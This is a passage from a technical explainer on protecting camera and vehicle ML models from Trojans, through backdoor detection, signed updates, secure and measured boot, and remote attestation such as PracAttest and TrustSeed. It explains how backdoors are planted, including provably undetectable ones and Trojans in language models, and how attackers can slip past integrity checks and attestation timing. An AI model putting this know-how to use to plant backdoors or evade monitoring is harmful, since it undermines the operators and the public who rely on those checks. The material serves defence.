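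The researchers tested 100 images from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of general objects. The vote caught all 37 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 8 of the 263 clean ones, with a rate of 1% to 6% in each dataset. The individual models were less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 missed all the poisoned images in the object dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 26% to 39% of the clean images, depending on the dataset. All five models are now outdated, and current ones might do better.

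The perfect score comes from only 37 poisoned images, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%. The question in the prompt is a more serious problem for a roadside camera. Real fog is not an edit or an object out of place, so there is no reason for a vision-language model that correctly recognises it to flag it as suspicious. Wahida and colleagues leave semantic backdoors, whose triggers are meaningful features of the scene, to future work.

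The system also ran on a laptop and sent the images to cloud services, so its results don't show how it would perform on edge hardware. The paper acknowledges that these services add delays, rate limits and privacy problems. Checking every frame from the road authority's 10,000 cameras would take 4.3 billion queries a day, which would cost $432,000 a day at a hypothetical hundredth of a cent per query. Checking one frame per camera per hour would cost $120 a day and could still sample a fog that lasts all morning, but it would almost always miss a truck that passes in ten seconds.

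Another approach is to guess the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) gives the defender a library of objects to try on the model, on the assumption that few objects can serve as inconspicuous triggers in face recognition. The researchers tested ten clean and ten poisoned networks, and added 101 object categories to the library to see whether the method would still work. A camera maker could build a similar library of fog, rain, glare and mud. The library would have to include different densities of fog and angles of light, and it would still miss any trigger nobody had thought to include.

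*DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers before the model is deployed, using only the model's outputs, so the search doesn't have to run on the camera. The researchers also tested it on a Trojan that misclassifies a ram only when the ram stands in a green meadow. This is closer to an environmental trigger than a sticker is, because the background activates the Trojan.

Detectors that run on the device have to share its processor with the model. Sarkar and colleagues used 100 blends for each image when they tested STRIP. A camera that did the same for one frame a second would need 101 classifications a second instead of one. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences almost never report running time or memory, so it is hard to say which defences would fit on a small device. *REFINE* (2025) describes CleaNN, from 2020, as the first complete system for stopping such attacks on embedded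 devices while they run. CleaNN learns the statistics of harmless data and looks for departures from them, so ordinary fog could be a problem for it too.

Inspecting the training images for triggers can also fail. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, planted Trojans with training images that had correct labels and did not show the trigger. Small changes to the pixels taught the model to respond to sunglasses. The strongest version of the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time for all five pairs of people tested. When the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat, the attack succeeded at most 36% of the time. Objects other than the intended trigger could also activate the Trojan.

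### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) also proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test of the model's outputs can reveal it.

The construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects updates. The attacker keeps the private key and builds the public key into the model. For each input, the model checks whether fine details of the input's numbers form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature without the private key.

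Let $f$ be the honest model, $\tilde f$ the Trojan model, and $A$ any efficient test that can submit inputs and read the outputs. The theorem states that

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A^{f}=1\big]-\Pr\big[A^{\tilde f}=1\big]\Big|\le \varepsilon(\kappa)$$

Here $A=1$ means that the test reports a Trojan, $\kappa$ is the length of the key, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The test therefore reports a Trojan almost exactly as often for the honest model as for the Trojan model. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of the world's computer security already depends on this assumption.

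An inspector who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. A second theorem covers this case for models in which part is drawn at random and only the rest is trained. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, nobody can efficiently distinguish them from honestly drawn ones, even with the full model and all its training data.

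Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under such assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true of a method that must work on every possible model, but some Trojans can still be detected. Neural Cleanse finds many that use small patches, and the AI agents described earlier found Trojans by reading the weights. The second theorem also doesn't cover the usual way of training deep networks, in which all the weights change.

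Fog cannot carry a digital signature, so the theorem does not explain why detectors miss weather triggers. Trojans triggered by a hidden signature are also poorly suited to cameras, because sensor noise would almost always corrupt the signature.

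## Signed updates and secure boot

A signature check tests whether the file on a camera is the one the maker signed. It can therefore catch a Trojan added after signing, even if nobody knows whether the trigger is fog, a date or a flashing light. Bad weather can't cause a false alarm, because the check doesn't use the camera's images.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the camera maker has trained a model for July and wants to send it to the road authority's 10,000 cameras. The maker first writes the manifest, a small file that describes the update. In *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz say a manifest format has to support, among other things, a sequence number, the new file's format, size and hash, the place where the device should store it, and a signature. They also recommend identifiers for the vendor and the class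 of device, so that a camera doesn't install a model meant for another product.

The maker then signs the manifest, which contains the model's hash. Let $M$ be the manifest, $\sigma$ its signature and $pk$ the maker's public key. The manifest gives a hash $h$ and a sequence number $v$, and the camera has stored $c$, the highest sequence number it has accepted so far. It installs a downloaded model $m$ only if

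$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,M,\sigma)=1,\qquad H(m)=h,\qquad v\ge c$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The camera then raises $c$ to $v$.

SUIT, the IETF's update scheme for small devices, puts these checks in a fixed order. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires the device to verify the signature before it interprets any other part of the manifest, because a malformed manifest could exploit a bug in the software that reads it. The device next checks that the update is compatible with it, then fetches the file, installs it and verifies the installed copy. The manifest contains these steps as simple commands, such as "copy", "compare the hash" and "run". At start-up, the device can use the same manifest to verify the file again before loading it.

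*Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes machine learning models, as well as firmware, among the files that a manifest can deliver in encrypted form. Both documents are still drafts awaiting publication, according to IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*.

An update also has to survive a power cut. Many devices have two storage slots and write the new version into the unused one, so the old version stays intact until the new one is ready. If the newest version fails to start, SUIT allows the device to try the next newest. This fallback makes the camera more reliable, but an attacker who can crash the new version might use it to bring back an old one.

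### Old models with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after the maker discovers a problem with the file. Suppose the June model was a Trojan and the maker replaced it in July. If the cameras checked only signatures, anyone who controlled the update server could send the June model again. The sequence number prevents this, because a camera that has accepted number 7 will reject number 6.

A camera that has been in a warehouse since May is still vulnerable, because its counter stands at 5 and it would accept the June model as new. Moran and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in the manifest for such cases, but this works only if the camera has a clock that the attacker cannot turn back.

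Attackers must also be unable to alter the counter. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes two ways to protect it in cars: tamper-resistant memory, and fuses in the chip that the device can burn but never restore. The number of fuses is limited. A camera with 64 fuses that burned one for each monthly model would run out after a little over five years, so a maker might burn one only when an older version is dangerous.

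Rollback protection can hinder recovery. If the maker finds a Trojan in the current model, it might want to return to the May model at once, but the cameras will reject the May manifest. The maker can instead sign a new manifest that has a higher number and points to the old file, because in SUIT the number belongs to the manifest. But it must first decide which old model is clean, since a Trojan that survives fine-tuning could have been there for months.

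### Several keys instead of one

The protections described so far depend on one private key. Makers often keep this key in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that produces signatures without releasing the key. But Moran and colleagues point out that if an internet-connected server uses the module to sign manifests, an attacker who takes over the server can make the module sign anything.

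The Update Framework, a specification that dates back to 2009, limits the damage by dividing the authority among four roles:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every list of files |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the newest |

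The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it constantly. A thief who steals only this key can hide new updates for a while but cannot add a file. The root keys should be kept offline, and the specification forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to approve files. A company can use one key for all four roles, but the specification describes this as insecure.

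Each role can also require several signatures. If a role has $n$ keys and requires $k$ signatures, and a thief obtains each key independently with probability $q$, the chance that the thief can sign is

$$P=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

If a thief has a $q=1\%$ chance of stealing any one key, requiring two signatures out of three reduces the chance that the thief can sign a malicious update from 1% with a single key to about 0.03%. The real improvement is probably smaller because thefts are rarely independent. Three keys kept in the same office, or held by three employees who approve whatever the build system sends them, offer little more protection than one.

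Uptane adapts this design to cars and adds a second source of authority. People at the manufacturer control the Image repository, which holds the signed files and changes fairly rarely. An automated server called the Director decides which car should install which file. Before installing a file, the car's main update computer checks that both sources list the same hash and length for it and that its release counter has not gone down. An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose among files the manufacturer has already signed, but cannot introduce a new one.

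Smaller computers in the car may skip this comparison and check only the Director's signature. An attacker who steals the Director key and controls the main update computer, which passes messages to the smaller ones, can then get them to accept a malicious update. Uptane's designers assume that an attacker does not compromise both repositories, or both kinds of computer in the same vehicle. A car maker could reduce this risk by requiring the full comparison on any computer that runs a driving model.

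The design delays updates because the Director must first check a signed report from every computer in the car. In *zk-ScalHard*, Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026) measured this for a car with 100 computers. The reports totaled 98.6 kilobytes and took about 15.4 seconds to verify. A roadside camera might need only one report. At the same speed, a single server could verify 10,000 cameras in about 26 minutes, which is tolerable for a monthly update.

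### The secure boot chain

The checks during an update protect the camera only at that moment. Secure boot repeats the verification each time the camera starts. The processor begins with code that the chip factory made permanent. This code verifies the bootloader, a small program that starts the rest of the system. The bootloader verifies the operating system, which verifies the application. If $s_i$ is one stage and $s_{i+1}$ the next, then $s_i$ starts $s_{i+1}$ only if

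$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(pk_i,\,s_{i+1},\,\sigma_{i+1}\big)=1$$

where $pk_i$ is the public key that stage $i$ trusts and $\sigma_{i+1}$ is the signature on the next stage. An attacker who replaces the operating system on a stolen camera will find that the bootloader refuses to run it.

No earlier stage can verify the first one, so Medam and Bruce stress that the whole chain depends on permanent first instructions and protected keys. An attacker who replaces the verification key can make the camera accept someone else's signatures.

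Many car processors contain a hardware security module for this purpose, usually a small separate processor with its own memory. The first-stage code may use it to verify a signature, or the module may hold the root keys itself and control which firmware can run. The main processor can send it requests but cannot change the keys or turn back the version counter, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

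Medam and Bruce also describe the limits of these modules. A well-timed disturbance in the power supply can make a chip skip a check, much as the fault attacks described earlier changed a single byte. A bug in the module's own firmware would affect the whole chain. Companies often use these modules for little beyond secure boot and key storage, so having a module in the chip doesn't mean that anything verifies the model.

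Signature checks take time and energy on a small device. Moran and colleagues let a bootloader verify the maker's signature once and then protect the manifest with a message authentication code, which is faster to check and uses a secret key on the device. This is worthwhile only if the device can keep that key secret, since anyone who extracts it can approve their own manifest.

### When the model is outside the chain

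Secure boot protects a file only if one of the boot stages verifies it. A camera's firmware rarely changes, so the maker can put it in read-only storage and include it in the chain of verified stages. The model changes every month, and the easiest place to put it is the writable storage that holds recordings and settings. If no stage verifies the model there, the camera might pass every check at start-up and then load a Trojan model.

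The neural networks in phone apps described earlier often had no protection of their own. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined the update methods of 200 Linux-based devices from 23 vendors and found five previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in a popular internet-connected camera that lets users add their own scripts. The update process treated the script file as data and verified it less strictly than the main firmware, so an attacker could hide commands in the file's name. A separate model file could easily be verified just as loosely, because it also looks like data to the software, even though it determines what the camera reports.

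The obvious remedy is to list the model in the signed manifest and verify it before every load. Model-signing tools already do something similar on servers by hashing all of a model's files and signing the list of hashes. Once the application is part of the secure boot chain, it can verify the model on the camera.

Linux can also check model files in the operating system. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file when a program opens it and checks the result against a hash or signature stored alongside the file. In enforcing mode, it blocks access if they don't match. A signature is safer for a model because the system updates a plain hash whenever a program legitimately changes the file, so an attacker who can write to the file while the device is running may get a matching hash as well.

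IMA checks only the files that its policy covers. One of Linux's built-in policies covers files owned by the administrator account, so it may miss a model that the camera's application downloaded under its own account. A maker who turns on IMA without adding a rule for models could easily believe mistakenly that the models are protected.

### Between the check and the use

An attacker can sometimes replace a model file after the device has verified it but before the device loads it. Suppose the application opens the file to compute its hash, closes it, and then opens it again to load the model. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the application loads the Trojan even though the check was correct. For a small model, the application can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, then verifying and running that copy.

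Large models are harder to verify because many programs don't read the whole file at once. They map it into memory, and the operating system fetches each part from storage when the program uses it, which can be long after the check. Linux's fs-verity feature makes the file read-only and verifies each block as the system reads it. This mostly solves the problem, provided the device gets the correct top-level hash from something the maker signed.

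*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) closes a similar gap in the graphics processor. Arm's Mali graphics chips contain a small controller whose firmware Linux loads from an ordinary folder. According to Hasan, nothing verifies this firmware, so an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can replace it and change a neural network's answers. The model's file stays unchanged, so checking its hash would not reveal the attack.

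FAARM moves firmware loading into the processor's most privileged software, which the operating system cannot alter. This software hashes the firmware, verifies the maker's signature, compares the version with a stored counter, copies the firmware into protected memory and locks that memory. An attacker cannot change the firmware after the check because the same protected software performs every step.

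Over 100 runs, hashing and signature verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking took another 0.22, for a total of 1.56. Hasan also made 50 attempts each to load tampered firmware and to roll back to an old version. Every attempt worked without FAARM and none worked with it. All of this ran in a software emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast FAARM would run on a real camera. The blocked attacks show that the rules are sound as far as they were tested, but a chip might not enforce the lock as well as the emulation did.

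FAARM accepts firmware only if its version is higher than the stored one, and then stores the new version. A device that loads the same firmware at its next start would therefore reject it, so the rule would need a correction. SUIT and Uptane avoid the problem by rejecting only lower version numbers.

The time needed to hash a model would also depend on its size. At 500 megabytes a second, a 20-megabyte camera model would take 40 milliseconds and a 2-gigabyte language model 4 seconds. Either delay would be acceptable for a camera that restarts once a month.

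### What an attacker can still do

Suppose the maker has done all this properly, so that updates need several signatures, the cameras reject old versions, and secure boot covers the model. The result depends on the attacker's access:

| Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|
| The update server | Cameras reject altered and outdated models, but the attacker can withhold new ones |
| Too few keys to sign an update | Cameras reject the attacker's model |
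| Enough keys to sign an update | Cameras accept the attacker's model |
| The model file on one camera | The camera rejects the file when it next loads the model |
| The model in one camera's working memory | The camera runs the altered model until it reloads the original |
| The training data or weights before signing | All 10,000 cameras accept the Trojan model |

An attacker who takes over a camera's operating system could switch off the model check. A restart restores the original software but doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

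The problem in the last row is the most serious, and none of the three specifications claims to solve it. The Update Framework treats the files it delivers as opaque. Uptane explicitly excludes malware in a trusted package and attacks on the build system from its scope. Moran and colleagues describe malware on a developer's computer that alters each file just before the maker signs it, and they concede that once attackers control the trusted source, "the possibilities for defense are limited".

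Signed updates can even help such an attacker. They ensure that every camera receives an exact copy of the Trojan, and the version counter stops anyone from simply reinstalling the previous model.

SUIT offers a partial remedy by letting devices require signatures from two organisations. Moran and colleagues give the example of a device that installs firmware only if one party has signed as its author and another has approved it for use. The road authority could hold the second key and sign only after testing the model on its own frames. Its tests might miss a rare trigger, but an attacker who had broken into the maker could no longer send the cameras a model that nobody outside the company had examined. However, urgent corrections would also have to wait for the second signature.

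### Evidence from before the signature

Other tools document how the maker produced the file. They are meant to show whether the signed model came from the data and code that the maker intended to use, which the final signature does not show.

A reproducible build lets a second team repeat the build and get exactly the same file. If someone inserted a Trojan on the first team's build server, the hashes of the two files will differ. This works well for ordinary programs and should work for converting a trained model to integers, provided both teams use the same converter, settings and sample data. Training is harder to repeat exactly, because rounding can differ between runs even on the same graphics processor, and the differences grow over thousands of steps. The maker can fix the order of operations, which slows training, but the slowdown may be acceptable for a small monthly fine-tuning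 job.

A perfect match proves only that both teams used the same training data and procedure. If the attacker mislabelled the trucks in that data, the second team will reproduce the Trojan.

Signed training records can narrow this gap. At each stage, the person or system responsible signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Uptane's designers recommend using in-toto, a framework for such records, alongside Uptane, and the Uptane community has approved Scudo, an extension for supply-chain protection. For the July model, the records might cover the labelled frames, the June weights, the training code and the converter. If an attacker changes the labels in storage after the labelling system has signed them, the hashes no longer match and the maker can stop the release.

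The records are only as reliable as the systems that sign them, as the Miasma attack showed. They also can't show that a frame was labelled correctly or that a pretrained model from another company was clean. If investigators later find a Trojan, they can still use the records to identify which data and earlier weights to examine, and which other products used them.

A transparency log, which is a public list of signed files, makes secret releases harder. People can add entries to it, but nobody can remove one without outside observers noticing. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a model is among $N$ entries, the log's operator sends about $\log_2 N$ hashes. For a million entries, this is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which even a small camera can check.

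If the cameras refuse any model without such a proof, a thief with stolen keys has to publish the Trojan model's hash before using it. The maker can watch the log for entries it didn't create. The road authority can also see whether the maker has released a model for just one camera. But when the maker unknowingly signs a Trojan, its log entry will look normal.

### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for road vehicles and applies in several places, including the European Union and Japan. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, protect them against manipulation, and assess whether each one affects approved systems or the vehicle's safe operation. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so a model's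 weights almost certainly count as software.

The regulation also requires appropriate processes for verifying and validating what the software does. Under this rule, an approval authority could reasonably ask how a manufacturer tests its driving models. However, the regulation has no specific requirements for neural networks or hidden triggers.

Roadside cameras come under a different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Adopted in 2024, it covers most products with digital elements but excludes vehicles already covered by the EU's type-approval rules. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, document the software components in their products, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and distribute security updates securely. Under the act as adopted, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other obligations from 11 December 2027.

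A camera that loads an altered model without checking it would probably violate the rule on unauthorised changes. The act is less clear about a model that was already a Trojan when the maker signed it. The general duty to assess risks could cover such a model, and the act's preamble mentions data poisoning in connection with high-risk AI systems. The EU's separate AI Act addresses the problem more directly, requiring makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and pretrained components.

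None of these laws prescribes a test for hidden triggers, so a maker could meet every requirement for signing and secure delivery and still unknowingly send a Trojan model to its customers.

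## Remote attestation of the running model

Secure boot and file verification both run on the camera, so the road authority can't tell remotely whether they worked or whether someone changed the model after it loaded. Remote attestation gives the authority evidence of what each camera is running, in a form that malware on the camera cannot forge.

### The exchange

The device, often called the prover, has to show a verifier which software or model it holds. The verifier, usually a server that belongs to the maker or owner, decides whether to accept the evidence. To decide, it needs a golden reference, which is a stored hash, output or model copy that it treats as correct.

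Frolikov, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks*, describe the usual exchange. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The device measures its memory, typically by hashing it, and returns a report that binds the measurement to the challenge. The verifier then checks the report and compares the measurement with its reference. If $r$ is the challenge, $\mu$ the measurement and $sk_d$ the device's private key, the report contains $\mu$ and the signature

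$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(sk_d,\;r\,\|\,\mu)$$

where $\|$ means that one string follows the other. The verifier accepts the report only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_d,\;r\,\|\,\mu,\;\sigma)=1\quad\text{and}\quad \mu\in G$$

Here $pk_d$ is the device's public key and $G$ is the set of golden references. During a staged rollout, $G$ would contain the hashes of both the old and new models.

The challenge prevents an attacker from recording a good report in May and resending it in June. The key prevents malware from forging a report, which would otherwise be easy because anyone with a copy of the approved model can compute its hash. Only the trusted attestation code may have access to the key, so devices often keep it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. Each camera should have its own key, because a thief who extracted a shared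 key from one camera could forge reports for the other 9,999.

Small devices sometimes replace the signature with a message authentication code, which is faster but requires the verifier to store the same secret key.

Malware can also block the attestation exchange. A camera that sends no report may be compromised, or it may have lost its connection in a storm. With 10,000 cameras, a lost connection will usually be the cause. But if the authority ignores cameras that don't report, an attacker can easily evade detection by blocking their reports.

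### Measured boot

A device that hashes its software only when a challenge arrives has to trust whatever program computes the hash. Measured boot builds a record from the first moments after the power comes on. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, and adds the measurement to a register in protected hardware, often a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. The rule for updating the register is

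$$R_{\text{new}}=H\big(R_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\mu\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The register starts from a fixed value, and software can add to it but cannot set it directly. If the camera measures its bootloader, operating system, application and model in that order, the final value depends on all four and on their order. Malware that starts third can add further measurements, but it cannot remove its own or find a measurement that brings the register back to the approved value, because that would require breaking the hash function. Only a restart resets the register.

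During attestation, the protected hardware signs the register's value together with the challenge. The device also sends a list of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain from the list, and if the result matches the signed value, it can identify any stage that differs from the reference.

Secure boot stops a device from starting software with an invalid signature. Measured boot lets the software start but records its hash, so that a verifier can decide whether to trust it. If an attacker signs a Trojan model with stolen keys, secure boot will accept it, but the device's measured boot report will contain a hash that is missing from the maker's build records.

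The record covers only what some stage measures. If the application loads the model from ordinary storage without adding its hash to the register, the camera's report will look correct whatever the model is. Even if the hash is added, it describes the model file at the time of loading, so the register won't change if the weights are later altered in memory.

The cost and complexity of hardware attestation modules make them hard to use in low-end embedded devices (Wang, Sun and colleagues, *SeCA*, 2026). Software-only attestation avoids the cost but depends on stronger assumptions about the attacker. Hybrid designs add a small amount of hardware protection.

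### Changes between checks

The road authority could ask each camera to measure its memory again while running, but a report describes the camera only at the moment of measurement. Frolikov and colleagues discuss malware that infects a device, carries out its attack and restores the original software before the next check. A smuggler's accomplice might put a Trojan into a camera's memory only for the ten seconds that a truck is in view.

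If the camera reports at a fixed time every hour, the accomplice can avoid that time. Random times are better, but the checks have to be frequent. If they occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, a change that lasts $d$ seconds escapes them all with probability

$$P(\text{escape})=e^{-\lambda d}$$

If the authority checks once an hour on average, a change that lasts ten seconds goes undetected 99.7% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the authority would need to check about every 3.3 seconds on average.

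Few devices can hash their whole memory that often. According to Frolikov and colleagues, a common microcontroller running at 8 MHz takes about 450 milliseconds to process 4 KB of program memory. At that speed, 64 KB would take more than 7 seconds, and the device might have no time for its normal task.

RATA, an earlier design that Frolikov and colleagues build on, avoids the repeated hashing. A small hardware addition records the time of the latest change to program memory where software cannot alter it. The device then attests to this 32-byte record instead of the entire memory. The recorded time also changes if malware is installed and removed between two checks. Another design, CASU, blocks all changes to program memory except authenticated updates. On a microcontroller whose model is compiled into its firmware, either design would protect the weights as well as the code.

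These designs target processors with at most 64 KB of addressable memory. A Linux camera writes to memory constantly, so a record of the latest write would be useful only if the hardware limited it to the region with the weights. That seems feasible, because the weights should not change between updates. Frolikov and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and a bit flipped by a disturbance in the memory chip might not register as a write.

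Checking a fleet's devices one after another leaves a further gap. Camera A might pass at noon and become infected at 12:05, before camera B passes at 12:10. The verifier would conclude that both are clean, although A no longer is. TRAIN, a protocol by Frolikov and colleagues, makes all devices measure themselves at nearly the same moment. Devices with synchronised clocks receive an exact time for the measurement, and the others estimate it from their position in the network.

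### Random pieces at random times

Most edge devices lack such hardware, but many have a TEE. In *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Abidi, Kumar and Sen used one to check a device in small pieces. A complete check of the Linux kernel took about 2 seconds on their Raspberry Pi 3, and the application had to stop while it ran. If a camera ran this check every 3.3 seconds, its application would be stopped more than half the time.

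Spreading one full check over several pauses would let malware move from a part that the device was about to check to one that it had just finished, so the researchers' system, PracAttest, makes the order and timing of checks unpredictable. It divides the kernel, about 8.5 MB, into 2,130 segments of 4 KB and stores a golden hash for each in the TEE. At each check, the TEE briefly halts the application, picks one segment at random and compares its hash with the stored one. It then waits for a random time before the next check. The maximum wait is shorter when the processor is idle, so most checks happen when the application is doing little.

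Suppose a device has $n$ segments, of which an attacker has altered $k$. If the device picks one at random each time, the chance that $l$ checks all miss the change is

$$P(\text{miss})=\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{l}$$

If one of 100 segments has a persistent change, 300 random checks miss it with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Checking the segments in a fixed order would find the change within 100 checks, but it would let malware that moves between segments escape. Random selection requires more checks but leaves no segment where malware is certain to avoid the next check.

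Abidi and colleagues tested PracAttest on three applications. The first measured air pollution and counted vehicles, the second controlled traffic lights, and the third recognised faces at a building entrance. They compared it with Shadow-Box, an older system that also adapts its checks to the processor's workload:

| Application | Mean attestation time, Shadow-Box | Mean attestation time, PracAttest | Time per inference, no checks | Time per inference, PracAttest |
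|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution and vehicles | 701 s | 14.3 s | 0.90 s | 0.95 s |
| Traffic lights | 947 s | 12.2 s | 0.53 s | 0.54 s |
| Face recognition | 18.9 s | 15.4 s | 1.36 s | 1.40 s |

The paper reports a 50- to 80-fold speedup in mean attestation over Shadow-Box, which applies only to the first two applications. For face recognition, which leaves the processor idle most of the time, attestation was only about 1.2 times faster. PracAttest is slower than an uninterrupted full check, which takes 2 seconds. It allows frequent checks without long interruptions, but increases inference time by 2% to 6%.

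The method's detection rate depends on how much the attacker changes. The researchers assume that malware occupies 0.5% of the segments, or about ten of them. In that case 1,608 checks, which take about 14 seconds, miss malware that moves between segments only 0.05% of the time. If the malware altered just one segment, the same number of checks would miss it 47% of the time. Detecting that change 95% of the time would take about 6,400 checks, or just under a minute. A change to one segment that lasted only ten seconds would escape detection about 59% of the time.

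In PracAttest, Abidi and colleagues use the TEE to check that nobody has tampered with the kernel. PracAttest itself doesn't check the model. It leaves application files to Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which is part of the kernel. Neither check covers weights that someone changes in memory after the application has opened the model file.

The same method would probably work on the weights themselves. A 20 MB camera model has about 5,000 segments of 4 KB, so 15,000 random checks would find a persistent change in a single segment 95% of the time. At PracAttest's speed, this would take a little over two minutes, or nearly four hours for a 2 GB language model.

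### Checking a model by running it

*TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that such sampling is unsuitable for large language models because a random piece is very unlikely to contain the few weights an attacker has changed. In the paper's extreme example, flipping a single well-chosen bit in GPT-2 Medium raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 37.70 to about $7\times10^{44}$.

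Their alternative is to run the model once and check the result. Nearly all of the weights take part in an inference, so a change to any of them can affect the last layers. But an attacker with a copy of the approved model could compute the correct results beforehand and send those. TrustSeed prevents this by temporarily changing the model in a different way for each check:

1. The verifier chooses a random token (a word or piece of a word) and a secret random seed, and sends both to the device. The seed travels encrypted, and only the TEE can read it.
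2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and change them slightly. The verifier makes the same changes to its golden copy.
3. Both run one inference on the token.
4. The TEE takes the activations of the last hidden layer and the output probabilities, hashes them together, signs the hash and sends it to the verifier.
5. The verifier compares this hash with its own, while the TEE uses the seed to undo the changes.

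The TEE changes each selected weight relative to its current value, for example by adding a small amount, so if it selects a weight that the attacker has altered, the difference from the golden copy remains.

The researchers measured how many weights the TEE has to change to make the results unpredictable. With 100 changed weights, about 25% of the output bits flipped, and with 700 or more, about 30%. A completely unrelated output would differ in 50%. In terms of entropy, 30% gives

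$$-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.7\log_2 0.7\approx 0.88$$

bits of uncertainty per output bit, out of a possible 1. The last layer of even a small language model has at least 512 activations, so guessing all of them is hopeless.

To test TrustSeed, Alsharkawy and colleagues planted Trojans in three language models. They poisoned the training data of RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, and edited 2% of the weights in the larger GPT-2 XL. All these Trojans had an attack success rate of 100% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. They also flipped the most damaging bits in RoBERTa (three bits) and GPT-2 Medium (one bit). TrustSeed detected all of these attacks.

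TrustSeed did less well on random changes. The researchers flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. TrustSeed detected a single flip about 70% of the time and seven flips 100% of the time. The paper's claim in its abstract of "reliably detecting even single-bit alterations" is fair for the single flip that wrecked GPT-2 Medium, but not for a flip in an arbitrary weight.

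If each flip has an independent 30% chance of escaping detection, seven flips all escape with probability $0.3^7$, or 0.02%, which fits the reported results. A second check might catch what the first one missed, depending on why the first one missed it. Language models store a table with a row of numbers for each token in their vocabulary, and an inference on one token looks up only one row. In the smaller standard version of RoBERTa, this table holds about 31% of the weights. That could explain the misses on RoBERTa, though not on GPT-2, which uses the whole table again to compute its output. An attacker who altered only the row for a rare trigger word in RoBERTa would then escape almost every check, because the verifier would catch the change only if it happened to pick that word out of about 50,000.

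Camera classifiers have no such table, but they may have a similar weakness. In many of them, a neuron outputs exactly zero unless its input is large enough. Some neurons in the *BadNets* traffic-sign network fired only when the trigger was present. On any other image, these neurons output zero, so changing their outgoing weights does not affect the last layer. TrustSeed's temporary changes might occasionally activate these neurons. Alsharkawy and colleagues tested only language models, so the detection rate for a small image classifier is unknown.

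Comparing hashes also requires the device and the verifier to compute exactly the same numbers. Processors can round differently, as in Möller and colleagues' attack, so a verifier that runs its golden copy on a server could reject a camera whose model is intact. To avoid this, the verifier would need the same kind of processor as the camera, or a model that uses only integers.

### Speed, and a hidden clean copy

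TrustSeed's main attraction is speed. The team compared it with PReFeR, a method that here hashed the entire model:

| Hardware | Model | How many times faster TrustSeed was |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | GPT-2 Medium | 7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | RoBERTa | 11 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge) | RoBERTa | 11.6 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge) | GPT-2 XL | 30 |
| Desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card | RoBERTa | 41 |
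| Desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card | GPT-2 XL | 127 |

The often-quoted maximum speedup of 127 times was measured on the desktop computer, while the edge devices gained 7 to 30 times. The speedup matters less for a small camera model. Even on a device as slow as Abidi and colleagues' Raspberry Pi, hashing 20 MB would take only about 5 seconds, which is acceptable once a day. The road authority would probably do better with a full hash, which detects any changed weight, than with a faster check that misses some changes.

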